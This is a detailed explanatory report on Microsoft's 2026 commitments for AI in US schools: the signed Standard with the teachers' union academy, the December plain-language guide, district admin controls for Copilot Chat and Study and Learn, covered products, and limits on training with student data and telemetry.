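# Microsoft's December 2026 safety and privacy commitments for AI in schools

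## What did Microsoft commit to, and why then?

On 2 December 2026 Microsoft published *Understanding AI for Schools*, a plain-language guide that explains to American families and schools how the company's classroom AI works, what protections come with it and what administrators can switch off. Justin Spelhaug, president of Microsoft Elevate, which oversees the company's work with schools, introduced the guide in a blog post the same day. THE Journal's *Microsoft Highlights AI Safety in New Guide for Schools* (2026) quotes one line of it: "These are not just principles: They are commitments schools can hold us to." The education news site EdSurge also covered the guide that day. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools* placed it in the context of a year of campaigning by parents who want AI out of the classroom.

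Microsoft made these commitments on 7 September 2026, not on 2 December as the headline might suggest. It did so by signing the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), a 31-page agreement (the Standard). The Standard has ten principles, and any US school district can have their protections written into its own contract with Microsoft.

Microsoft produced the guide because Principle 7 of the Standard required a plain-language guide to its products within 90 days of signature. The deadline was 6 December, and Microsoft met it four days early. Under the same principle, the guide is general information, not a warranty or a service commitment, and no district or parent can enforce it. A school that wants to hold Microsoft to a commitment would need to rely on the Standard itself, which Microsoft signed in September.

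### From a training academy to a signed agreement

The Standard is an agreement between Microsoft and the National Academy for AI Instruction (the Academy), which trains teachers to use AI. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the second-largest US teachers' union, announced the Academy on 8 July 2025 (TechIntelPro, *AFT Partners with Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, and UFT for National AI Academy*, 2025). The AFT's partners were its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), and three AI companies, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies backed the project with $23 million over five years, and the Academy is based in the UFT's Manhattan headquarters.

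The union had already published nine principles for classroom technology in 2024. Through the Academy, it also asked any company that wanted to work in schools to meet "gold standards" of safety, privacy and data security. In late May 2026, Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, said that the companies had kept their promise not to influence the training curriculum but had been slower to sign on to the standards, because signing would oblige them to change their products (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans*).

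Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, signed the Standard on the morning of Labor Day, 7 September, and Weingarten signed that afternoon. They announced it with Michael Mulgrew, the UFT's president, at the union's headquarters on 9 September. Microsoft opened the terms to districts on 1 November, five weeks before the Standard required it to, and the guide followed on 2 December. The principles run for two years from signature and lapse unless both sides renew them in writing.

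Only Microsoft Corporation, as the "AI Provider", and the Academy signed in September. Weingarten signed for the Academy under her union title. The signature pages have room for other companies, and Keierleber reports that Anthropic has since adopted the Standard. Neither the UFT nor any school district is listed as a party, although the UFT helped announce the deal and THE Journal describes it as an agreement with both unions. Districts are customers who can choose to adopt the terms.

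Microsoft therefore helps fund the body responsible for holding it to the Standard. Weingarten's assurance that the companies had not interfered in the Academy's work was about the curriculum and came before there was a signed agreement to enforce, so it does not settle whether the funding could affect enforcement. A district with the terms in its own contract can enforce them without the Academy's help, which reduces this concern.

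### The ten principles

The Standard covers generative AI products that Microsoft designs and markets mainly for education. Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, a fact sheet for educators and families, condenses the ten principles to a line or two apiece. Shorter still, and with a few details from the full text, they come to this:

1. Microsoft may not train AI models on students' or educators' data, with one narrow exception for safety and security.
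2. Products may collect only the data they need to deliver the service that the district bought.
3. Districts and students own their data, and Microsoft may not sell it or use it for advertising or product development.
4. AI may not make decisions for teachers or students without meaningful human review or prior approval, and companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or foster emotional attachment, are off limits.
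5. Microsoft must hold or pursue independent certifications, report data breaches within 72 hours and answer for violations.
6. Security must match the sensitivity of the data, with access controls and a yearly penetration test by outsiders.
7. Families must have plain-language material about the products and their privacy and safety.
8. Products must be accessible and fair to all students, and Microsoft must fund an independent study of how they perform for different groups.
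9. Districts must have notice of significant new features, control over them, and the freedom to take their data to another supplier.
10. The bans on training and sale never expire, and the duties to delete data and report breaches continue after the contract ends.

Microsoft describes itself here as a data processor, a company that handles personal data on a customer's instructions, rather than a controller, which decides for itself how to use the data. When a pupil is under 13 and the law requires a parent's consent, the Standard leaves obtaining it to the processor's customer, the district.

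Two federal laws underlie the arrangement. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) protects the privacy of students' education records, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data online from children under 13. Both laws are much older than the AI products in question. Gioino (2026) pointed out in the Fortune article *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* that COPPA predates generative AI by more than two decades and does not address how companies train models.

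A district adopts the Standard by asking Microsoft, which then adds the protections to the district's existing privacy agreement or licence, or attaches them as an addendum. K-12 Dive reported that the district does not have to renew or renegotiate anything else.

In Gioino's account of the September press conference, Smith said that the protections would take effect on 1 November for every district Microsoft works with, whether or not the district did anything. But the signed text binds Microsoft to the principles for customers who have "opted in", and the company's fact sheet describes terms that districts "can add". Smith may have meant that Microsoft would run its products the same way for everybody, but a district without the terms in its contract would have no contractual claim under them if the company stopped. Spelhaug told EdSurge that by early December about two dozen districts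 had expressed interest in adding the terms.

### The pressure on Microsoft

American schools had tried to keep AI out once before. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release. New York City blocked it on school devices and networks the next month, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland followed. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, reports that this resistance soon weakened. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace the chatbot, and by August Los Angeles was looking into a more permissive policy. Those bans came from administrators faced with a chatbot that could do pupils' homework, whereas the campaign of 2025 and 2026 came from parents, many of whose complaints were about AI that the schools had brought in themselves.

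Kelly Clancy, a mother of three in Brooklyn, told EdSurge that she became alarmed when her fourth-grade son said AI-powered reading assessments were pushing out physical books. In 2025 she joined other parents in demanding a moratorium, and she founded a group called Parents for A.I. Caution. In *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, Haimson, another New York campaigner, petitioned the incoming mayor, Zohran Mamdani, to stop new contracts for AI products and to pause the student-facing and data-mining products already in use, including those in the curriculum.

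New York City's first AI guidelines, in March 2026, contained no restrictions, according to *NYC's DOE AI Ban* (Hidalgo, 2026), an analysis for the civic-technology group BetaNYC. In June a majority of the City Council wrote to Mayor Mamdani to ask for a pause. He had repeatedly sidestepped the question, according to NewsTimes' *Majority of New York City Council Members Urge Mayor Mamdani to Pause* (2026), though he said he understood parents' concerns.

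The demand had meanwhile spread beyond New York. In April, more than 250 child-safety experts and groups called for a moratorium on AI in schools. According to Gioino, their major reasons included the training of models on student data, the tracking of students, and AI decisions that no human reviews. Principles 1, 2 and 4 of the Standard address these three complaints.

Then Microsoft's own partner turned. In the summer of 2025 the AFT had wanted a "seat at the table" with the AI companies. On 27 May 2026, in a speech at the National Press Club in Washington, Weingarten proposed three bans:

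- on all screens below grade 3, online tests included, unless there is a compelling reason such as support for a disability;
- on student-facing AI, meaning tools such as digital tutors that pupils use themselves, throughout elementary school;
- on companion chatbots for students under 16.

The union thought older students should use AI tools only with a teacher supervising. In *Tapping the Brakes on Devices*, Weingarten (2026) argues that a pupil who can get an effortless answer from a chatbot skips the work of thinking a problem through, which is what school is for. She added in May that she wanted neither a ban on AI nor "a bonfire of Chromebooks". Even so, the union, which had taken Microsoft's money to train teachers in AI, now wanted to keep AI tools away from every elementary pupil in the country.

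### What New York and Los Angeles restricted

On 2 September, eight days before the start of term, New York City imposed a moratorium for the 2026–27 school year on student-facing generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. The moratorium covers every grade from 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds, through grade 8. The New York City Mayor's Office, in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), put the number of pupils affected at nearly 600,000, two-thirds of the system's total.

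High schools got partial limits, which short accounts of the policy tend to omit but Hidalgo describes in detail. In every grade, the city bans companion chatbots without exemption and blocks ChatGPT, Claude and similar services. High schools may try out five vetted tools, each under a trained educator, in at most five classes per school and with at most 50,000 students citywide. If 600,000 pupils are two-thirds of the total, about 300,000 remain above grade 8, so the pilot can reach at most one in six of them. That explains why Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, could describe the ban as reaching "most high schools" while other reporters described it as stopping at middle school.

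The exemptions are broad, covering assistive technology for students with disabilities, tools for multilingual learners, career programmes such as computer science, some assessments, and centrally approved software such as e-books. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, translate and write messages, but not to grade, decide who moves up or graduates, or counsel a student in crisis. The city also dropped more than 38 classroom programs or had their AI features switched off.

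Los Angeles took a blunter approach. Software now blocks all generative AI tools on the district's student laptops and tablets, Dale (2026) reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* for the local news site LAist. The decision surprised parents and the district's school board. The block covers all grades, including high school, for the 2026–27 school year, while the district reviews its AI policies. EdSurge describes Los Angeles as following New York's lead, but Dale dates the Los Angeles announcement to Tuesday, 1 September, the day before Mamdani's, so the country's two largest districts acted at nearly the same time.

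Keierleber's article describes "nationwide efforts to ban AI in schools". Parents in many places have raised similar objections, but the major victories that the article credits to them are in these two districts. When Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*, covered the decisions for Education Week, it was still unclear whether other districts would follow. Statewide action had gone furthest on mobile phones, which at least 38 states had restricted or banned in school by May 2026. A technology company had reason to take that precedent seriously, since it showed how far a campaign about children and screens could spread.

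### Why September

The parties signed the Standard five days after Mamdani's announcement. That is too little time to draft and negotiate 31 pages, and the joint announcement from the AFT and Microsoft (2026) refers to "months of intense negotiations", so the moratoriums cannot have produced the agreement by themselves. But at the end of May, Weingarten was still describing the companies as slow to commit. Microsoft agreed to commit at some point in the following three months, while the council majority wrote its letter and New York and Los Angeles prepared their restrictions.

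Microsoft's official reason is that federal and state governments have made no meaningful rules for AI in schools. Until they do, Spelhaug told EdSurge, "companies have a very special responsibility". The lack of rules explains why the promises took the form of a contract, but the backlash better explains their date, because meaningful rules were also missing in 2025, when Microsoft helped to found the Academy and signed nothing of the kind. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026), presented the agreement as a response to the backlash, and Spelhaug came close to agreeing when he called the terms a chance to "address some of the concerns that are being echoed".

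Microsoft also had a commercial reason to sign. The Standard keeps its product in classrooms under conditions, instead of removing it as a moratorium does. New York and Los Angeles both plan to use the year to audit the AI tools and other technology they buy for schools. ABC News reported that the audits will focus on privacy, openness and accountability. The Standard includes commitments on all three. A supplier that already offers enforceable terms at the audit has a better chance of being let back in when the year ends. This is an inference from the incentives, but it fits the timing better than the absence of legislation does.

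The unions saw no conflict between the contract and the bans. The headline material of the joint announcement describes the agreement as building on New York's "screen and AI ban", and Microsoft published those words on its website. The AFT went further and claimed that the city had adopted the union's framework. Hidalgo and Clancy credit parents instead. Mulgrew, who stood beside Smith on 9 September, told Education Week that he still supported the moratorium. He wants teachers with AI training to go through the materials "before we ever think about lifting" it.

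## What does the December guide tell families and schools?

Principle 7 of the Standard determined much of what the December guide had to contain. It requires Microsoft to explain in plain language what its educational AI products can do, which features are on or off by default, and what administrators can change. Microsoft must also give schools and families a list of frequently asked questions about how the products work, data privacy, safety, security and responsible use. Both were due by 6 December.

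Before then, Microsoft had to review its drafts with the Academy and consider the Academy's comments in good faith, though the Academy had no veto. Microsoft must also send the finished materials to its American education customers, offer webinars about them and review them with the Academy once a year. These products can change a lot within a year. The control that THE Journal singled out in its account of the guide did not exist when Microsoft signed the Standard, and the company plans to preview Microsoft Classroom, a new platform with built-in AI lesson planning and tutoring, in early 2027.

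### Products, ages and default settings

Microsoft publishes the operating details of its classroom AI on its support pages and education blog. Administrators will need these as well as the guide, because what a pupil can do depends on exactly what each setting covers.

Most of the student controls concern Copilot Chat, a general-purpose chatbot that pupils open with a school account. Study and Learn is an "agent" within it, meaning a version of the chatbot with its own instructions, in this case to act as a tutor. According to Microsoft's *Study and Learn Agent overview*, it works from notes, slides and other files the pupil uploads, or from any topic the pupil chooses, and can produce flashcards, quizzes and similar exercises. Schools with a Microsoft 365 Education licence get it at no extra cost. Teachers have their own AI tools, such as Teach, which helps them plan lessons.

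Children under 13 cannot use Copilot Chat or Study and Learn. Pupils aged 13 to 17 can use them only after their district turns Copilot Chat on, which it does partly by filling in an age-group field on each account. Microsoft tells administrators to mark children of 12 and under as "Minor" and older pupils as "NotAdult". These labels are easy to confuse, because a 15-year-old is also a minor in ordinary English. Any student marked "NotAdult" gets access to Copilot Chat, so the age limit depends on the district keeping accurate records.

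For a school, as opposed to a university, the main defaults are these:

| Feature | Default | What the district can change |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat, under 13 | Blocked | Nothing |
| Copilot Chat, ages 13 to 17 | Off | Turn it on |
| Study and Learn opens with each new chat | On, once pupils have Copilot Chat | Turn it off, or lock pupils into it |
| Lock to Study and Learn | Off | Turn it on for all students |
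| AI overviews in students' Bing searches | Off | Remove them completely with an extension |

Administrators can also control whether Copilot Chat searches the web for its answers. They can set this for the whole district and make exceptions for particular groups or users.

Microsoft tells administrators that conversations with Study and Learn stay inside the district's own Microsoft 365 environment, under the district's existing retention rules. The company keeps no separate database of student data for the agent and does not use students' prompts or the agent's replies to train the underlying models. Filters screen the conversations for self-harm, sexual content, violence and hate. These assurances are in line with the Standard, but they come from a support page, which Microsoft can change at any time.

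### Locking Copilot Chat to Study and Learn

Study and Learn opens by default with every new conversation, but a pupil who wants a finished essay can switch to ordinary Copilot Chat. Microsoft acknowledges that several schools had kept Copilot Chat off for 13- to 17-year-olds because they worried that a general-purpose chatbot would do the work for tired pupils facing a deadline.

Until late 2026, schools had no single switch to prevent this. A Microsoft FAQ advised administrators to allow agents for students, then individually block every agent except Study and Learn. New agents arrived unblocked, so administrators had to keep checking for them. The instructions also didn't cover turning off the ordinary chatbot.

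On 2 November, in Microsoft's *Lock Copilot Chat to just Study and Learn Agent's tutoring mode*, the company announced that a proper lock was coming "in response to strong customer demand". The notice mentioned neither the union nor the Standard. Microsoft has since finished rolling the lock out, and calls it the top request from schools worldwide. An IT team sets it up as follows:

1. Turn on Copilot Chat for pupils aged 13 and over, by registering the organisation as a school and filling in the age-group field.
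2. In the Microsoft 365 admin centre, open Settings, then Org settings, then Microsoft Education.
3. Under "Study and Learn in Copilot", choose "Pre-select and lock Copilot to only use Study and Learn", and save.
4. Wait for the change to reach pupils' accounts, then sign in with a student account to check it before telling classes.

A district that has so far kept Copilot Chat off has to give pupils the chatbot before it can restrict it. Because the restriction takes time to reach everyone, some pupils may have the unrestricted version for a while.

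Once the lock is on, pupils cannot dismiss Study and Learn, return to standard Copilot Chat or use any other agent, including one that a friend shares by link. They can still upload files and see their old conversations. If a pupil reopens an earlier chat with the standard chatbot, Study and Learn answers any new messages, and the pupil sees a notice explaining the change. Chats with other agents become read-only. Teachers and other staff keep their existing version of Copilot.

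The lock extends to Copilot Chat in Microsoft's Edge browser, so a pupil cannot get round it by opening the chatbot beside a web page. It also applies when pupils open Copilot Chat from the main menu or side pane of Teams, Microsoft's classroom and meeting software, or Outlook, its email program. It does not cover Copilot Chat in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, or the premium Copilot features in Teams and Outlook. Using Copilot Chat in Word, Excel and PowerPoint requires a premium licence, so that gap affects only districts that have bought such licences for their pupils. It is serious for those districts because pupils write their essays in Word.

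The setting is also all or nothing, so administrators cannot yet lock it for 13-year-olds and leave it open for 17-year-olds. Microsoft says schools have asked for this option and has invited feedback. Administrators can already turn Copilot features on or off for chosen groups, which is the kind of control Principle 4 requires for covered products (whether Copilot Chat is one is a separate question). The lock applies only to Microsoft's chatbot, so a district that wants to keep pupils off other companies' chatbots has to block those separately.

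Study and Learn may withhold answers less strictly than the name of the lock suggests. Microsoft promises that the agent will not write essays or solve homework. It is supposed to ask questions, give hints and respond to the pupil's attempts. Yet Microsoft also advises pupils to think a question through "before looking at the solution", which implies that a solution appears at some point, at least in the practice exercises. THE Journal's description is safer, because it says only that the agent encourages pupils to work through problems instead of immediately giving them answers. A description of the settings doesn't show whether pupils learn more this way.

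### Trust and supervision

Microsoft presented the release as an attempt to win over people who distrust AI in schools. Spelhaug told Keierleber that AI is "moving faster than the trust that we need to build", and that innovation should never harm a child's learning or well-being. He said AI can hold back pupils' academic progress when schools use it casually, without oversight from teachers. But he considers it "a pretty valuable tool in many scenarios" when it helps pupils explore their course materials and put them in context.

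That is a sensible distinction, and a larger concession than companies usually make about their own products. But the lock does not provide the oversight Spelhaug had in mind, because it changes how the chatbot responds without involving a teacher. Microsoft makes each pupil's chats, quiz results and flashcard progress private by default, and teachers see them only if the pupil shares them. The company's reason is that pupils practise more honestly when they do not fear that mistakes will affect their grades. That may well be right, but the default also means that a pupil can spend an evening with Study and Learn, as Microsoft intends, without any teacher knowing how it went. The AFT's position in May was that older students should use AI only under a teacher's supervision, which a locked chatbot on a laptop at home does not provide.

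Microsoft directs administrators to Purview Communication Compliance, one of its monitoring tools, for conversations that are harmful rather than unproductive. This leaves the monitoring to the district's IT or compliance staff, who are unlikely to know the child.

Teachers have some influence through assignments. In Teams, or in another learning platform connected to it through Microsoft's software, a teacher can attach Study and Learn to an assignment, and the agent then starts with the instructions and supported files already loaded. The teacher can attach ordinary Copilot instead, and can set a guideline that allows AI freely, limits it to editing or brainstorming, or rules it out. Microsoft states that these guidelines do not technically block AI use outside the assignment. If a teacher chooses "No AI use allowed", the button that opens the chatbot disappears from that assignment, but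 the pupil can still open Copilot Chat in another tab.

### What schools can hold Microsoft to

Spelhaug's line about "commitments schools can hold us to" is true only of the Standard, and only for a district that has put the Standard's terms into its own contract with Microsoft. Such a district can use whatever remedies that contract provides. The line appeared in the blog post that introduced the guide, so a parent who read the post and the guide together could easily think it covers the guide too.

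A disclaimer in Principle 7 makes the guide general information and not a warranty. If Microsoft had missed the December deadline or published something useless, only the National Academy for AI Instruction could have brought a claim under that principle. The Academy would have had to follow the Standard's procedure of notice, discussion and time for Microsoft to fix the problem.

Suppose a guide says a feature is off by default, but a district discovers that it was on all along. The district would have no claim under Principle 7 and would need to find a term in its own contract that Microsoft had broken. If the district had adopted the Standard, it might cite Principle 9, under which Microsoft may not activate features that collect new kinds of data without giving notice and a way to manage the settings. A district that had never adopted the Standard would have to rely on its ordinary licence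 and on the law. The Standard leaves existing legal rights intact, including those under consumer protection law, so the disclaimer would not necessarily protect Microsoft if a guide were seriously misleading.

There is a decent argument for the disclaimer. If customers could sue over any sentence in a guide, Microsoft's lawyers would write it, and families would not get the "Plain language, not legal language" called for in Principle 7. But families cannot enforce what the guide says. The enforceable terms are in a contract between Microsoft and the district, to which parents are not a party.

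A guide to Microsoft's products cannot show parents what their own child is using. Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* promised in September that families could expect clear information about how schools use AI and what data the products collect. Microsoft can describe what Copilot Chat does, but parents have to ask their district whether it has turned the product on, locked it to Study and Learn or bought premium licences for its pupils.

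Under Principle 7, the district also answers families' requests about a particular child's data when Microsoft acts only as a data processor, which is how Microsoft describes its role. Microsoft must give the district reasonable help in using existing tools, such as administrator portals and data request forms.

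## Which products and data are covered?

A district that adopts the Standard does not get its protections for everything it buys from Microsoft. The ten principles apply only to covered products, which the Standard calls "AI Provider Educational Products". To count as one, a service or feature has to meet four conditions:

- It uses generative AI.
- Microsoft designed and marketed it primarily for students, educators and administrators.
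- People sign in to use it.
- They use it under an agreement between their school, district or other educational body and Microsoft.

The definition then excludes general-purpose products for productivity, collaboration, communication, search, cloud computing, software development and workplace assistance, even when schools license them. This exclusion is easy to miss because Microsoft's fact sheet for families omits it, though it refers readers to the full text, and K-12 Dive described the agreement as a standard for AI in schools that use Microsoft's products.

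The generative AI condition excludes some of the software that parents have complained about. A program that listens to a child read aloud and counts the mistakes may use AI that isn't generative. The AI-powered reading assessments that alarmed Kelly Clancy in Brooklyn might fall outside the definition, even if Microsoft had made them.

The last two conditions exclude personal accounts. Microsoft offers a free version of Copilot to anyone with a personal account, and acknowledges that many students use AI at home. The Standard does not cover pupils who use that version for homework, regardless of what their district has signed.

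The customer must also be an educational body in the United States. This covers more than school districts and appears to include private schools and universities. Schools in Australia and Japan cannot claim these protections, although Microsoft quoted Australian schools and described Japanese classes when it promoted Copilot Chat for teenagers. Microsoft also quoted Puerto Rico's education department, but the Standard does not specify whether "United States" includes the territories.

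### Microsoft's products under the definition

The Standard contains no list of covered Microsoft products. One of its addenda has a space for a product's name and version, but only for products that the Academy itself uses, and the parties left it blank when they signed. Applying the definition to Microsoft's own descriptions gives these results:

| Product | What it is | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
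| Study and Learn | Tutoring agent for pupils | Yes |
| Teach | Lesson-planning tools for teachers | Yes |
| Learning Zone | AI app for creating lessons | Yes, if used under a district's agreement |
| Microsoft Classroom | Platform for assignments and grades, not yet released | AI features yes, the rest unclear |
| Copilot Notebooks | AI workspace built around the user's own files | Unclear |
| Copilot Chat | General-purpose chatbot | Probably not |
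| Word, with or without Copilot | Word processor | No |
| Bing | Search engine | No |

The definition most clearly fits Teach, which Microsoft's *Modern Work Plan Comparison Education* calls "purpose-built for education", and Study and Learn, which it presents as a learning companion for students. Both run inside general-purpose software, but that should not exclude them, because the definition covers "services or features" and a feature can qualify when the product around it does not. The exclusion should not remove a feature that passes the main test either, because it opens with "For the avoidance of doubt", a phrase lawyers use to clarify a definition without changing it.

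Microsoft describes Learning Zone as a free "AI-powered learning app built for educators". In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) opened the app for trial on all Windows 11 devices for a year. The district's agreement probably covers teachers who try it with a school account but not those who try it without one.

Microsoft Classroom, which Microsoft is building for schools and universities, will combine assignments, grades and class notebooks with AI tools. If the whole platform counts as one "service" that uses generative AI, everything in it is covered, including the gradebook, which doesn't need generative AI, but if each feature counts separately, only the AI tools are covered.

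Word is a productivity product, and adding Copilot to it does not show that Microsoft designed it mainly for schools. In October 2025 Microsoft announced an academic version of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its premium assistant, at $18 per user per month, but a school price does not show that the assistant was designed mainly for schools either. Copilot Notebooks is harder to classify, because Microsoft promotes it to students as a way to turn class materials into study guides but supplies it as part of the general Copilot app.

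Bing falls under the exclusion for search. In November 2024, Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* already listed Bing Search Services among the services outside the Data Protection Addendum, the contract that governs how the company handles customers' data.

### Copilot Chat

Copilot Chat matters most because it is the chatbot that pupils aged 13 and over get when their district turns AI on. It uses generative AI, and pupils sign in to it under the district's licence. Any dispute about its coverage would be over whether Microsoft designed and marketed it primarily for education.

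A district would have plenty of Microsoft's marketing to quote. In early 2025 a page on Microsoft's website called Copilot Chat "your AI assistant for education". Microsoft's announcement that teenagers would get access included a lot of praise from schools, including from an assistant principal who credited the chatbot with pushing students "beyond knowledge recall".

Ordinary Copilot Chat is probably not a covered product. The definition requires a product to be both designed and marketed for education, and the exclusion expressly covers products that schools license but that were not designed mainly for education. Microsoft's *Built for the complexity of education* (2026) does recommend Copilot Chat to educators and staff as "a secure, everyday AI experience". But the chatbot comes with Microsoft 365, the office software that Microsoft also sells to businesses, and it works in Outlook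 and PowerPoint, which suggests that it was not designed mainly for education.

A district could still contest this by arguing that the version for teenagers, with its age controls, is a separate service. It could also cite the Standard's guiding principle, "When in doubt, protect the students, families, and educators." But courts usually give a specific exclusion more weight than a general statement of purpose. Microsoft's product terms do not settle the question either. Under the early 2025 terms for Copilot Chat, Microsoft's products could share customer data with one another, and each product's own terms governed what it did with the data.

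A pupil might ask Study and Learn about the causes of the First World War, get a question back instead of an answer, and switch to ordinary Copilot Chat to try again. The Standard protects the first conversation but probably not the second, even though the pupil typed the same words into the same window. A district can close most of this gap by locking Copilot Chat to Study and Learn.

The second conversation would still have some protection. Microsoft applies the same data protection terms to Copilot Chat as to the rest of Microsoft 365, and promises not to use the data to train foundation models (the large models on which its AI products run). That promise is narrower than the Standard's ban, which covers training any AI model. The district would also have to get the Standard's other protections, such as the ban on companion chatbots, from another source.

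A district can avoid a dispute over whether Copilot Chat is covered by asking Microsoft to name it in the contract. Under the Standard, districts may request terms that "meet or exceed" its own, but Microsoft does not have to agree to more. If the contract doesn't list the covered products, a district might not learn how Microsoft interprets the coverage until something has gone wrong.

### The exemption for Speaker Coach

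Microsoft negotiated an exception for two education tools, Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, which help students with public speaking. Addendum C of the Standard exempts them from the prohibited practices in Principle 2. Those practices include making voice prints, tracking a pupil's gaze, inferring emotions and building long-term profiles, all of which otherwise need the district's written approval.

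An exemption makes sense because software cannot coach a speaker without analysing the speech, or show progress without some record of earlier attempts. Read literally, though, the wording also exempts the two tools from the same list's bans on keystroke logging and continuous location tracking, and from its rule on parental consent for children under 13. COPPA's own consent requirements still apply.

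Addendum C adds that the tools process only the data they need for coaching, during an activity the user starts, and not for monitoring or profiling. This reads more like a description than a duty, because it lacks the "must" that the Standard uses elsewhere. A cautious district could ask Microsoft to make it a contractual obligation. The exemption does not affect the other nine principles, or the opening rule of Principle 2 that a product may collect only the data it strictly needs.

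### The data from one pupil's session

Imagine a 15-year-old whose district has adopted the Standard. She opens Study and Learn from a biology assignment to which her teacher has attached instructions, uploads her notes and asks for a quiz on photosynthesis. The quiz takes nine seconds to load, and the software records the delay. Three of the Standard's definitions apply to the data from her session:

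- Student data is any information directly related to an identifiable student. It includes her notes, her prompt, the quiz, her answers, her device's identifier and anything the tool remembers about her.
- Covered data is all student data, plus data that educators, administrators or the district own or generate when using a covered product. The teacher's instructions count, even if they do not mention a pupil.
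- Telemetry data is technical and operational data about the product that nobody could reasonably link to an individual student or educator. The nine-second delay qualifies once Microsoft has removed everything that points to her.

The definition of student data is "intentionally broad", and anyone unsure whether something is student data must treat it as such. Sparks reported that the definition includes keystrokes and eye-tracking. The signed definition lists neither, but its list only gives examples, and both would qualify if they related directly to an identifiable pupil.

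The definition of student data is not limited to data in covered products, and all student data is covered data. A district could therefore argue that Microsoft may not train on a student's essay in Word. Microsoft would reply that the principles bind it only "across every AI Provider Educational Product", and Word is not one. Microsoft has the stronger case, because excluding general-purpose products would achieve little if the data in them were covered anyway.

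### Why telemetry is different

Microsoft may not use covered data for product development, but it may use telemetry data for "product improvements", security, debugging and planning computing capacity. The district's rights to own and delete data do not extend to telemetry. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach does not apply to telemetry either, because the Standard defines a breach as unauthorised access to covered data or its loss or alteration.

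Microsoft still may not use telemetry to train generative models, profile students, personalise an individual student's results, advertise, or infer behaviour. The training limit is looser than the one for covered data because it mentions only generative models. Microsoft could apparently train other kinds of model on telemetry, such as one that predicts when its servers will be overloaded.

Usage statistics are harder to classify than loading times. Suppose Microsoft finds that 400 pupils gave up on a quiz at the fourth question. Microsoft could not use a list of their names to redesign the quiz, because the list would be covered data. It might be able to use the total, if that counts as telemetry. This depends on whether data about pupils giving up is "technical and operational", and on whether Microsoft is inferring behaviour from it. The Standard does not explain either term.

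An essay with the pupil's name removed should not count as telemetry, because it is not technical data about the product. Principle 1 supports this with the statement that "De-identification is not a loophole", but it then allows de-identified data to "be used for Telemetry Data" without repeating that the data has to be technical. On a loose reading, Microsoft might claim the right to use the essay to improve a product, though it still could not use it to train a generative model.

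That would be risky, because removing names does not always hide who somebody is. Sparks gives the example of a pupil whose essay describes a family fight on holiday in Maine and shows signs of dyslexia. One teacher uploads information about reading support for a group that includes pupils with dyslexia. Another asks an AI tool for help with a letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce after a trip to Maine. Together, these could identify the pupil and reveal the disability and the divorce. Studies have found that AI models can often re-identify people in this way, although Sparks notes that none has tested student data.

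Her example involves essays and prompts, which should remain covered data, so it is a better argument against the loose reading than against telemetry itself. Technical records can also identify people, though. If only one pupil in a small district uses a screen reader, a crash report that mentions the screen reader points to that pupil. The definition excludes such a report from telemetry because somebody could reasonably link it to an individual. But Microsoft decides which records count as telemetry, and the Standard sets no technical test for that decision.

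When a district exports its data, Principle 3 requires Microsoft to identify any category of covered data it has left out, such as some telemetry, and give a reasonable justification. A district that wants to check where Microsoft draws the line could start by asking for a list of the omitted categories.

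## What may Microsoft do with students' and teachers' data?

### The ban on training

In a district that has adopted the Standard, Microsoft may not use covered data to "train, fine-tune, update, benchmark, or otherwise improve any AI model". Principle 1 of the National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Microsoft allows one exception, for safety and security. The ban includes benchmarking, which means scoring a model on a set of test examples and doesn't change the model. So Microsoft may not use a class's essays to check how well its chatbot understands eighth-grade writing.

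Microsoft's *Study and Learn* describes a pupil who talks through the argument of a history essay with the tutoring agent, which replies with questions. Suppose a 14-year-old working on an essay about the Great Depression types that his own father lost his job in the spring and that he hasn't slept properly since. Pupils do tell chatbots such things. ABC News reports that millions use them for emotional support and personal advice as well as schoolwork, often without knowing where the conversations end up. Study and Learn fits the definition of a covered product, so the boy's remark is covered data and Microsoft may not train on it.

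The ban extends to de-identified, aggregated and transformed data, so it still applies if Microsoft removes the boy's name from his remark. Microsoft also may not have a model generate a hundred similar remarks from his and train on those. It may use synthetic data (artificial examples that imitate real ones) only if covered data played no part in creating it and nobody could reasonably trace it back to a pupil, a teacher or a district.

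The ban also covers data that Microsoft collected before the district adopted the Standard. Principle 1 forbids new training on that data, but it does not require a company to withdraw or retrain a model already trained on it. This omission probably matters little for Study and Learn, since Microsoft already promised not to train its underlying models on those conversations. It would matter more if a company that had trained on pupils' work signed the Standard later.

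The ban also applies to Microsoft's subsidiaries, partners and subprocessors (outside companies that handle data on its behalf). It does not cover a model that the user has added and Microsoft did not supply. The ban remains in force after both the district's contract and the Standard end.

A district has no practical way to inspect a model to see whose essays it was trained on. The Standard therefore requires a yearly statement, signed by a senior Microsoft officer, confirming that the company did not train on covered data outside the safety exception. The officer must also confirm that no data, lessons or improvements passed from the safety systems into other models or products. Microsoft has to give the statement to the Academy, but only on request. A district that wants its own copy may want to ask for one in its contract.

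### The safety exception

Microsoft may use covered data for safety and security if it meets all the conditions in Principle 1:

- The processing must be reasonably necessary to detect, prevent, investigate or remedy harm to users or threats to the product's security. The examples include self-harm, child sexual abuse material, grooming, threats of violence, bullying and software vulnerabilities.
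- Microsoft may use the data only for that purpose. General model training, profiling, personalisation, advertising, market research and other commercial uses remain off limits.
- It may process only the minimum amount of data reasonably necessary.
- It may keep the data only for as long as the safety purpose or the law requires, and must then delete or de-identify it.
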